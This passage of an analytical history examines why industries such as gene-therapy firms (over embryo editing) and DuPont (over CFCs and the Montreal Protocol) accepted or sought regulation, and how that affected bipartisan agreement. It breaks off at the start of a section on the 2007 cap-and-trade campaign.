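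The NIH relaxed its rules in the following years as laboratories gained experience and the expected harms did not occur. Berg and his colleagues were probably sincere, since they had delayed work in their own field, but they had overestimated the risk.

### What biotechnology companies wanted in the 1980s

By the mid-1980s companies were preparing to sell engineered plants and microbes. In June 1986 President Reagan approved the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, according to a White House statement at the Reagan Library. It divided the new products among the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency, which would regulate them mostly under existing laws. Time magazine summarized the 475-page document as meaning that biotechnology needed no new regulations. The main change was to reduce overlap, for instance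 by letting two agencies review a product at the same time.

In September 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies 'flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines* reported that companies welcomed the guidelines. Jeremy Rifkin, a prominent opponent of the industry, said the companies had in effect written the guidelines and the administration had "rubber stamped" them. David Kingsbury, who led the White House working group, denied any direct industry input and said many scientists considered his group overzealous.

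Late in 1986, four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush and asked for federal rules on genetically modified food, as Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen reported in *Biotechnology Food* (2001). The company hoped regulation would win the public's trust. "We bugged him for regulation," recalled Leonard Guarraia, one of the four, who added that there were no products at the time. He said this some fourteen years later, but it is believable because it is a slightly embarrassing thing for a former executive to volunteer.

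The meeting cannot have led to the Framework, because Reagan had approved it months earlier. Monsanto wanted the government to vouch for its products at a tolerable cost, but it did not want strict rules. Industry leaders of the time told the National Academies that burdensome regulation would let foreign companies overtake American ones, and Richard Mahoney of Monsanto said it would be "a tragedy of enormous proportions" if biotechnology's promise went unfulfilled.

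The biotechnology industry got low-cost regulation in 1992, when the FDA announced that it would treat most foods from engineered crops like other foods and let companies decide whether to consult it before selling them. Public trust was harder to win. The headline of a 2001 article by Eichenwald and colleagues described the industry's story as a debacle.

Monsanto trusted its technology but made its request because it worried that the public might not. The request was therefore not a case of industry skepticism, though to outsiders it would have looked much the same as one from a company that feared what it was making. It is also little evidence of agreement between parties, since the administration could carry out the Framework without a vote in Congress.

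### Why gene-therapy companies opposed embryo editing

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place inside a living cell. Editing a patient's somatic cells, such as liver or blood cells, affects only that patient. Editing an embryo soon after fertilization can change every cell of the future child, including eggs or sperm, so the change can pass to later generations. Biologists call this heritable or germline editing.

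In early 2015 rumors spread that researchers had edited human embryos with new, more precise tools. On 12 March, Edward Lanphier and four co-authors responded with a Nature article, "Don't edit the human germ line", in which they asked scientists not to modify embryos even for research. Lanphier ran Sangamo BioSciences, a gene-editing company in California, and one co-author was a senior scientist there. Lanphier also chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade association that then represented more than 200 companies, research institutions and other groups.

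The article's stated motive was fear that "a public outcry about such an ethical breach" would hold back the use of gene editing to treat patients, as Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* reported. Later in 2015 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine itself called for a voluntary moratorium, citing too many unknowns about safety and ethics. The American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy (ASGCT) and a Japanese society took a very different view of somatic editing, saying in a joint statement that existing scientific methods were good enough to deal with its safety problems and that it was unlikely to raise new ethical ones.

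Embryo editing raised serious technical doubts. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that an editing tool can cut DNA in the wrong place, or cut in the right place and leave the cell to repair it badly. It may also change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, which produces a mosaic. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing before a pregnancy begins, and those may be free of errors even if others are not. In 2020 the US and British national academies found it "difficult to envision" a method that could check every cell.

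Newer tools make fewer mistakes. In one recent study of somatic cells, researchers reduced unintended insertions and deletions to fewer than one in 500 edits. These tools do not solve the problem of mosaics, and scientists have done little testing of them in human embryos.

### How a spending rider blocks embryo editing

On 18 December 2015, nine months after the Nature article, President Barack Obama signed a spending law with a rider on embryo editing. A rider is an amendment that has little to do with its bill's main purpose. This one was set to expire with the year's funding on 30 September 2016, according to *The FDA is prohibited from going germline*, but Congress has renewed it ever since. People often call it the Aderholt Amendment, after Representative Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican.

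The rider blocks trials of embryo editing without making it a crime. Before testing a new treatment on people, a company must ask the FDA for an exemption from the ban on distributing unapproved drugs. The exemption normally takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives the request, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only stopped the FDA from reviewing requests to edit embryos, a trial might have been able to begin once the 30 days passed. U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 37* also forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging such a request, which "shall be deemed to have not been received," so the 30 days never start and a trial cannot legally begin.

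Researchers with private money can still edit embryos in a laboratory, as Science's *House Spending Panel Drops U.S. Ban On Gene-Edited Babies* (2019) notes, but they cannot legally use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

Congress had used its power over spending to end the supersonic airliner and the breeder reactor. This time it used that power to restrict private companies, by refusing to fund the review they need. This was much easier than passing a separate law, because a member who disliked the rider would have had to vote against funding much of the government or persuade the committee that wrote the bill to remove it.

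In the rider's first four years, Congress added it quietly and without debate, according to RAPS's *House Appropriators Target Areas for FDA Improvement*. The votes from those years are therefore weak evidence that the parties agreed on embryo editing, although neither party's leaders were defending the practice. Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, wrote in May 2015 that editing the human germline for clinical purposes was a line not to be crossed for the time being.

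### The attempt to remove the rider in 2019

The debate finally came in 2019, after Democrats had won control of the House. Removal was hard to argue for that year because the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and scientists around the world had condemned his work.

In May a House subcommittee nevertheless left the rider out of its draft bill. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reported that the subcommittee's chairman, Georgia Democrat Sanford Bishop, had removed it despite being torn over the question. Much of the pressure to remove it came from scientists, patient advocates and bioethicists with an interest in a different procedure, mitochondrial replacement (three-person IVF), according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?*. In this procedure,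 doctors combine the parents' main DNA with a donor egg so that the mother does not pass on a disease carried in her mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The rider covers this too because the change can be inherited.

Aderholt proposed restoring the rider in the full Appropriations Committee on 4 June. Jeff Fortenberry, a Nebraska Republican, argued that nearly every nation accepted such a prohibition because of the unknown risks, as Stein reported in *U.S. House Committee Votes To Continue Ban On Genetically Modified Babies*. Nita Lowey, the New York Democrat who chaired the committee, complained that the rider stopped the FDA from judging applications on their merits, but she and Bishop accepted the amendment. Several other Democrats supported it reluctantly and asked for a study of mitochondrial replacement, according to BioCentury's *House committee votes to reinstate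 human germline gene editing ban* (2019).

Wagner's *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA* notes that the committee approved the amendment by voice vote, so there is no count by party. Catholic World Report's *House committee debates ban on editing human genes* (2019) described the consent as nearly unanimous. The vote is much better evidence of cross-party agreement than the quiet renewals, because the Democrats held the committee majority and had already removed the rider, but let a Republican restore it.

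The rider was still in force in early December 2026. The spending law that Trump signed in November 2025 carried it through the end of September 2026. On 4 June the House passed a bill for the following year by 213 to 210, and the House Appropriations Committee's *House Passes H.R. 8646* (2026) lists keeping the gene-editing provision among its achievements. The bill also covers farm programs, food aid and much else, so the close vote doesn't mean that the parties have split over embryos. It has not become law. A stopgap signed on 2 September funds the government only through 11 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Stopgaps normally continue the previous year's conditions along with its money, so Congress must soon renew the rider or let it lapse.

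### The ten-year moratorium and the start-ups

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the ASGCT and the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Its backers included Devyn Smith, chief executive of Arbor Biotechnologies, and Miguel Forte, who ran Kiji Therapeutics and was president of the ISCT, according to Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing*.

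This went well beyond the voluntary pause of 2015. The three organizations wanted governments to strengthen legal prohibitions, and they wanted researchers who broke the moratorium to be denied money and academic rewards and to have restricted access to equipment and materials. Their announcement, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), gave safety as a reason but also warned that moving too soon could damage the credibility of genomic medicine as a whole.

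Several start-ups disagreed. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her company Manhattan Project, the first to announce publicly that it would try to produce gene-edited babies. The company, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, said it was advocating a revision of the rider. It closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which says it will operate only in the United States and under independent ethical review. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal prohibition (*Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*). Laws written for seriously ill patients seem unlikely to cover an embryo.

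Undark reported that a third company, Preventive, was considering experiments abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. A fourth, Bootstrap Bio, advertises its interest in genes for intelligence.

The established organizations responded by repeating their position. The ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) cited news of commercial efforts to make heritable editing seem normal. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026), Smith and Hunt again argued for waiting at least ten years. Some owners of the technology also restrict its use by contract. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the newer editing methods, told Undark that its written licenses prohibit modifying the human germline.

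Some developers of gene editing now support limits on it, and others oppose them. The start-ups could persuade some Republicans who favor deregulation or want to expand fertility treatment, and observers told NPR in 2025 that the Trump administration might loosen the rules. As of September 2026, creating a gene-edited baby was still illegal in the United States, according to Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026).

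### Would Congress have acted without the industry?

Religious and ethical objections could easily have produced the rider on their own. Congress did not need the gene-editing industry's advice to adopt a separate rider, in force since 1996, that bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Many people on the left also opposed heritable editing because they feared a new form of eugenics. More than 40 countries had prohibited it before Lanphier's article appeared. And the industry had asked for a voluntary moratorium in 2015, whereas Congress passed a binding restriction.

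The best argument that the industry's position on embryo editing mattered is a comparison with embryonic stem cell research. In 2006 Congress voted to expand federal funding for stem cell research, and President George W. Bush vetoed the bill. Nearly all Democrats in Congress supported the bill and most Republicans opposed it. The religious objection to using embryos was much the same as with embryo editing, but most scientists in the field and many patient groups wanted the stem cell research. With embryo editing, the main trade association sided with the objectors, so Democrats who might have defended promising medical research against religious conservatives had few researchers or companies to defend.

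One weakness of this comparison is that supporters of stem cell research hoped to treat common diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's, whereas hardly anyone needs embryo editing to have a healthy child. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Democrats may therefore have accepted the rider because they saw little benefit in removing it, whatever the industry thought. Most likely, moral objections produced the rider and the industry's position made it easier to keep.

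The companies gave up very little by taking that position. In a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, researchers estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve parents who would almost certainly pass one of these disorders to every embryo. At $2 million each, a price in the range of gene therapies for patients, twelve births would bring the entire industry $24 million a year. At a few thousand dollars each, which one of Preventive's founders thought possible in 2024, the total would be less than $100,000.

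A cheap edit before birth might compete with the expensive treatments that gene-therapy companies sell. That gives the companies some of the same motive as Stigler's railroads, though so few births are eligible that the competition would be slight for now. The stronger motive, which Lanphier and colleagues stated openly, was to protect somatic editing from a scandal.

The market could be much larger if parents bought edits to make their children taller or smarter. About 96,000 babies were born through IVF in the US in 2023. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, one biotechnology founder argued that enhancement was the only real use for germline editing. Scientists doubt that editing would work for a trait like intelligence, which depends on many genes as well as upbringing. If it did work, the start-ups would lose far more from the rider than the companies that supported a moratorium would.

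## DuPont and the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, 1974 to 1990

Unlike the gene-therapy companies, which opposed a service that few of them wanted to sell, the American chemical company DuPont gave up a product it had sold for decades. It accepted worldwide limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1986 and decided in 1988 to stop making them. Falkner (2005) notes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that people often cite the resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, as one of the clearest examples of business influence over environmental negotiations. The Senate approved the treaty with no votes against. But DuPont had resisted restrictions for more than a decade, and it had not yet agreed to give up CFCs when the Senate voted.

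### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are cheap, do not burn and are not poisonous. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel the contents of spray cans, make insulating foam and clean electronic circuit boards. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

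In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that the stability that made CFCs useful also made them dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

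Ozone in the stratosphere screens out more than 99% of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Scientists in the 1980s estimated that a 1% loss of ozone let in 2% more ultraviolet, and that each extra 1% of ultraviolet could cause up to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. By those estimates, a 3% loss of ozone could cause up to 180,000 more cases.

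### Resistance from 1975 to 1986

In a New York Times advertisement in June 1975, DuPont wrote that if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds." About two weeks later, according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the ozone-depletion theory "a science fiction tale."

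Some of DuPont's customers acted before regulators did. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger the public, so the agency did not have to prove harm. It banned most CFC aerosols the following year. European governments did much less, and by one estimate American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market.

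In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its rules to other uses of CFCs. DuPont then helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 companies that made or used the chemicals. In *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, Linden (1993) called this a masterstroke of lobbying, because small businesses in every congressional district could influence lawmakers more than a few giant chemical companies. Senator John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, remembered "a parade of CFC users" telling him what he was going to do to their refrigeration businesses. Support in Congress for further limits disappeared.

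The science also seemed to become less alarming. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, but in 1982 and 1983 it lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%. Ronald Reagan's election had made new rules unlikely, and DuPont almost entirely stopped its research on substitutes. Accounts differ on how much it had spent by then, with Linden giving $15 million and Falkner about $70 million.

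The reassuring forecasts depended partly on CFC production staying flat. DuPont's representatives repeatedly told scientists at meetings that the market was mature. But after the recession of 1982, output grew by roughly 7% a year, fast enough to double in about ten years. In March 1986 the EPA confronted the industry with three independent studies that predicted growth. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist then at NASA, had believed the companies and later accused them of "stating lies." DuPont officials said they had not known until 1986 that the market would grow.

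### From a ceiling to an end date, 1986 to 1988

In May 1985 British scientists reported that early-spring ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator, writes in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that American and Japanese satellites had missed this "ozone hole" because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below model predictions. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to model what would happen to the ozone layer if CFC production kept growing. They found significant losses in almost every scenario.

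On September 16 the industry alliance dropped its total opposition to controls and asked the US government to consider "a reasonable global limit on the future rate of growth" of CFC production capacity. A State Department paper attached to Benedick's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987) quotes the statement.

Ten days later DuPont issued its own statement, signed by Joseph Glas, head of the division that made CFCs. Glas wrote that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. But because scientists could not say how much growth would be safe, and might not be able to for decades, he considered it prudent to limit emissions worldwide. He added that substitutes could be on sale in volume in roughly five years if someone provided "the necessary incentives." Both statements accepted a ceiling on CFCs but not a cut.

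Governments then went further than the companies had offered. In September 1987, 24 nations signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to freeze consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% by mid-1994 and by another 30% by mid-1999. A DuPont spokeswoman, Cathy Forte, told the Los Angeles Times that the cuts were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment." She said substitutes were five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. The alliance estimated that even a freeze would cost the United States $1 billion between 1988 and 2000.

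In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and early in March its chairman refused, according to NJIT's chronology, *Additional Dates of Interest*. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production entirely. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs* (1988), Glas gave the turn of the century as the target date.

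DuPont did not yet have a proven replacement for its main products. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont's best candidate for refrigerators and car air conditioners, 134a, needed at least five more years of safety tests. Another promising compound, meant for cleaning electronics, had recently turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. The company was risking its lead in a market worth $2.7 billion a year.

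### Profit from substitutes and fear of an American rule

Maxwell and Briscoe explain DuPont's change of position mainly by its commercial interests. After the aerosol ban the industry had too many factories, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, a higher range than its spokeswoman gave in public. At five times the price, it could earn the same revenue from a fifth of the volume, though not necessarily the same profit, because the substitutes also cost more to make. Few rivals could afford the factories needed to make them, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Refrigerator buyers would barely notice the higher price, since the coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

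But hardly anyone would buy an expensive substitute while CFCs were freely available, so DuPont needed governments to create a market by restricting CFCs. Environmental groups wanted the same restrictions for other reasons. Maxwell and Briscoe call this a coalition of "the green and the greedy", which is close to Yandle's idea of "bootleggers and Baptists".

DuPont also feared that the United States would act alone. Steed and Kevin Fay, the alliance's director, thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. They had good reason, because the EPA had settled a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, by agreeing to propose a decision on further CFC rules by May 1987 and make it final by November. The aerosol ban had already reduced DuPont's share of the world market, and a rule that applied only in the United States could have reduced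 it further.

This fear explains the timing better than profit does. DuPont had identified substitutes by the late 1970s but put them aside because nothing obliged customers to buy them. By 1986 regulation had become much more likely. DuPont also asked for a transition of 20 to 30 years, when the EPA wanted ten, and objected to cuts in September 1987. It would have had little reason to do either if it had mainly wanted to sell substitutes quickly. The prospect of new sales probably made a treaty acceptable to DuPont rather than giving it a reason to seek one.

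Profit may have mattered more once the company had committed itself. In January 1990 it warned Congress that bringing the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site. But in 1991, when it was already investing heavily in substitutes, its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable. President George H. W. Bush then moved the American deadline to the end of 1995.

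The market was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed CFCs to capture some of the extra profit from their scarcity, and in 1990 it limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which DuPont had planned to sell as replacements. HCFCs are closely related to CFCs but do less damage to ozone. Compounds like 134a, which contain no chlorine, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve a treaty amendment limiting them, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *US ratifies global phase out of HFCs*.

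### Conscience and scientific evidence

DuPont's executives gave a more flattering account. Dwight Bedsole told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Abbotts (1990) reports in *Making of the Ozone Hole* that Glas's children called the news "fantastic" and that Glas said it felt good to do something important. On this reading, the company kept its 1975 promise by waiting for reputable evidence and acting nine days after the panel published it, although no law yet required it to stop production.

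DuPont's conduct between the promise and the decision is harder to defend. It cut its research on substitutes and assured scientists that the market was flat when it was growing. It had also kept the right to decide which evidence was reputable. Linden reports that the world produced nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988.

Bedsole's testimony may also be true but prove little. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that managers had already moved toward substitutes in 1986, so they may not have needed to discuss money again. One vice president urged colleagues to announce the phase-out before a competitor did, so that DuPont would get most of the public credit. Glas and the company's scientists may well have been sincere. The 1988 decision is closer to a statement against interest than the 1986 decision, but by 1988 DuPont had less to lose.

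Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives much of the credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who changed the policies of both the US government and DuPont. McFarland, the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, is an example of how this could happen. He and Steed recommended the phase-out to the head of their division as soon as the panel's report came out.

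Governments signed the treaty on weaker evidence than people may now assume. Benedick told the Senate that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. But Rowland said that the hole "changed everything" because it convinced governments that there was a problem. Both may be right, since the hole could alarm politicians before scientists agreed on its cause. Research aircraft found the chlorine that implicated CFCs at about the time of the signing, but scientists did not announce the finding until some two weeks later. Fear of the hole therefore helps explain the treaty, and measured ozone losses help explain DuPont's later decision to stop production.

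### The companies that used CFCs

Falkner points out that most companies that used CFCs took little part in the dispute before 1987, although some had lobbied Congress through the alliance. He argues that the companies' later choices of technology did much to determine how fast governments could tighten the treaty.

Electronics manufacturers had insisted that they needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and chemical companies agreed that it would be especially hard to replace. But in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small Florida firm announced a cleaning fluid derived from citrus fruit. AT&T later pledged to halve its CFC emissions by 1991 and end them by 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Pledges to Halt CFC Emissions by '94*. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business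 and did not get to sell these customers a substitute.

Refrigerator and air-conditioner makers had closer ties to the chemical companies and waited for them to find an answer. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990.

Falkner also thinks that DuPont's phase-out announcement changed what governments considered possible. Other producers would find it harder to call CFCs essential if the largest one said it could do without them. The German producer Hoechst accepted an eventual phase-out that December and later set a target of 1995. In June 1990 the treaty's members met in London and agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Other causes also contributed, including the panel's report and environmental campaigns in Europe, so Falkner's account explains the speed of the phase-out more convincingly than the decision to have one.

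### The split in the Reagan administration

Early in 1987, during the treaty talks, a group led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel tried to weaken the American negotiating position, with support from the Commerce Department, the White House budget office and the White House science office (National Security Archive, 2024). They questioned the science and the economic cost. Paul Gigot, a White House fellow, warned that a Republican administration might end up allied with Germany's Green Party. Some opponents of the treaty suggested that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses.

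The State Department and the EPA wanted deep cuts, and the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially skeptical, helped their case. The council calculated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths through 2165, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. It calculated that a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, and thought that this cut was worth the cost too.

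Industry's change of position helped the treaty's supporters in this argument. On 1 June Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the cabinet's Domestic Policy Council, that American industry now officially advocated at least a global freeze. Shultz believed, from contacts with companies, that they could meet a 20% cut with existing products and that the market could achieve the rest in time. His other reasons, in the letter attached to Benedick's 1987 memo, included a loss of credibility abroad and the danger of rules that bound only Americans. Benedick later recalled that companies stayed conspicuously out of the campaign against the treaty, so Hodel's group could not claim to speak for them.

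Congress was also pressing for action. On 5 June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution calling for a prompt cut in CFCs of at least 50% and their virtual elimination. Bills in both chambers would have imposed American cuts of up to 95% without waiting for other countries. Chafee, who had bills of his own, asked Benedick at a hearing in May whether they were helping the negotiations, and Benedick said they were.

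Reagan met the Domestic Policy Council on 18 June and wrote in his diary that he did not have the answers. Six days later he initialed its list of options. According to the council's memo, only the State Department and the EPA wanted the second cut to take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the treaty's members voted to reverse it. Reagan chose their option. Historians disagree about his reasons, and some have speculated that his own operations for skin cancer influenced him. Lee Thomas, who headed the EPA, later told TIME that Reagan supported environmental measures, especially once it was clear that businesses supported them and that there was a market for alternatives.

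Reagan sent the treaty to the Senate on 21 December 1987, according to the EPA's *President Reagan on Montreal Protocol Ratification* (1987). The Senate approved it by 83 to 0 on 14 March 1988, according to Voteview. Democrats held 54 seats, so at least 29 Republicans must have voted for it. The EPA had already proposed the rule to apply the treaty to American companies, which would have to cut CFC production to half its 1986 level by 1998, as the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reported.

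### Which came first

| Date | Who acted | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September 1986 | Industry alliance | Accepts a global limit on growth |
| 26 September 1986 | DuPont | Accepts a limit on worldwide emissions |
| 5 June 1987 | Senate, 80–2 | Calls for a cut of at least 50% |
| 24 June 1987 | Reagan | Approves seeking a 50% cut |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments in Montreal | Agree to a 50% cut |
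| 14 March 1988 | Senate, 83–0 | Approves the treaty |
| 24 March 1988 | DuPont | Will end production |
| September 1988 | EPA | Calls for a complete phase-out |
| June 1990 | Treaty members in London | Agree to end production by 2000 |

Business accepted a ceiling on CFCs about nine months before the Senate resolution and Reagan's decision, but both parties agreed on a 50% cut while DuPont was still saying that no cut was necessary. DuPont decided to end production ten days after the Senate approved the treaty, so the decision cannot have won any of the treaty's 83 votes. It may have influenced the EPA, which first called for a complete phase-out six months later. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) described the EPA's call as a major policy change.

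The 1986 reversal was partly a response to politics. Under the 1977 law and the EPA's court deadline, the industry already faced the threat of American regulation, which might have come without its consent. But the alliance's lobbying had helped to stop new limits earlier in the decade. When that lobbying eased, a Republican president could choose a strong treaty without fighting the companies it would bind. Business acceptance probably made it easier for Republicans and Democrats to agree and steered them toward a treaty, but it did not determine how strict the treaty would be.

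### Four conditions to check elsewhere

DuPont dominated the CFC market both in 1980, when it organized opposition to regulation, and in 1988, when it gave up the product. Comparing those years helps show which conditions made a large producer willing to cooperate. Governments can restrict a technology without these conditions, as the United States did with aerosols in 1978, but its makers are then likely to resist more.

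The first condition is that few companies make the product. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major producers of CFCs, so one company could break the industry's united front. For another technology, a reader can check the five largest producers' share of world output and how much time and money a newcomer would need to replace them. This condition already held in 1980, so it was not enough alone.

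There also have to be substitutes, preferably ones that the existing makers can sell. In 1986 DuPont could name possible replacements and estimate that they would be ready in about five years. Some substitutes were available sooner. In 1988 food packagers agreed to switch to a compound, already sold by DuPont and a rival, that did 95% less damage to ozone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. The test is whether producers can name a replacement, a price and a delivery date, and whether they expect to sell it themselves. A replacement owned by another company, like AT&T's cleaning fluid, makes a ban easier for users but gives the original maker no reason to support it.

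Measurable harm matters because it limits how long a company can dispute the danger. DuPont's 1975 promise did not specify how much ozone loss would count as a hazard, which left the company free to argue for years. For another technology, it should be possible to state in advance what measurement would show serious harm, who would take it, and whether the manufacturers would accept the result. CFCs met this condition only partly when governments signed the treaty, and much more clearly after the panel's report in March 1988.

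Finally, the rule has to bind foreign rivals. One can check whether the countries in an agreement account for most of the world's production and use, whether their compliance can be verified, and whether a country loses trade by refusing to join. Reagan noted in a 1988 statement that the Montreal Protocol could take effect only if at least 11 nations with two-thirds of world consumption ratified it (Reagan Library 1988). He had also told his negotiators to seek restrictions on CFC-related imports from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years, but industrialized countries consumed more than 80% of all CFCs, so DuPont's main competitors still faced the same limits.

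## Carbon limits, Facebook's currency and facial recognition, 2007 to 2022

In January 2007, nearly twenty years after the Montreal Protocol, DuPont and nine other large companies joined four environmental groups in asking Congress to limit greenhouse gases. The House passed such a limit in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Business doubts about two newer technologies also led to no federal law at the time. Several payment companies abandoned Facebook's planned digital currency in 2019, and in 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft either stopped offering facial recognition to American police or promised not to start.

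### How cap and trade works

The companies and environmental groups called themselves the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). A founding list on beSpacific includes General Electric, BP America, Lehman Brothers and Duke Energy, which ran twenty coal-burning power plants. USCAP's *A Call for Action* (2007) urged Congress to make emission cuts mandatory without waiting for other countries. Under its proposal, emissions could stay at or slightly above current levels for the first five years, but would have to fall by 10% to 30% within fifteen years and by 60% to 80% by 2050.

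The group wanted to do this mainly through cap and trade, in which the government limits total pollution and issues permits for that amount. A company must hand in one permit for each ton it emits, and it can buy extra permits or sell spare ones.

Suppose two power plants each emit 100 tons, and the government gives each of them 80 one-ton permits. Cutting a ton costs the old plant $50 and the new plant $10. If each cuts 20 tons, they spend $1,000 and $200. But if the new plant cuts 40 tons, for $400, it can sell 20 permits to the old one. At $30 each, the old plant pays $600 instead of $1,000, and the new plant makes $200 after paying for its cuts. Emissions still fall by 40 tons, but the cuts cost $400 in total instead of $1,200.

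The companies cared a great deal about who would get free permits. If the government in this example had auctioned the permits at $30 instead of giving them away, each plant would have been $2,400 worse off, although emissions would have fallen by the same amount. USCAP asked Congress to give away "a significant portion" of the permits at first and phase out the free ones over a reasonable period.

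Cap and trade seemed likely to appeal to both parties. President George H. W. Bush had used it against acid rain in 1990. Bartosiewicz and Miley, two journalists who studied the climate campaign, report that sulfur dioxide pollution then fell by 64% at a fraction of the expected cost. It also did not look like a tax, and environmental groups had considered a tax hopeless since an energy tax failed in 1993.

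### What the companies stood to gain

Some of the founders expected to make money from a carbon cap. General Electric was the country's largest manufacturer of wind turbines, and DuPont made fourteen of the products used in each turbine. Duke had more to lose, since it was building two more coal plants when it joined, but it also had a lot of nuclear capacity.

Many of the companies also thought regulation was coming anyway. In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. Several states were designing their own limits, and companies wanted one federal law that would preempt them. Michael Parr of DuPont told Bartosiewicz and Miley, "You're either at the table or on the menu." Peter Darbee, who ran the California utility PG&E, warned that waiting until after the 2008 election could bring "solutions less sensitive to the needs of business."

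More than a dozen other large companies joined the partnership in May 2007, including General Motors, its first carmaker, according to Environmental Defense's *U.S. Climate Action Partnership Doubles, More CEOs Call for Cap on Carbon* (2007). Staff from the member organizations spent what Parr called thousands of hours negotiating around one conference table. Electric utilities wanted the largest share of free permits because they had historically emitted the most, and oil refiners wanted a large share too. The group published a detailed plan in January 2009. The National Wildlife Federation, which thought the plan too weak, had already left.

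### Why so few Republicans voted for the cap

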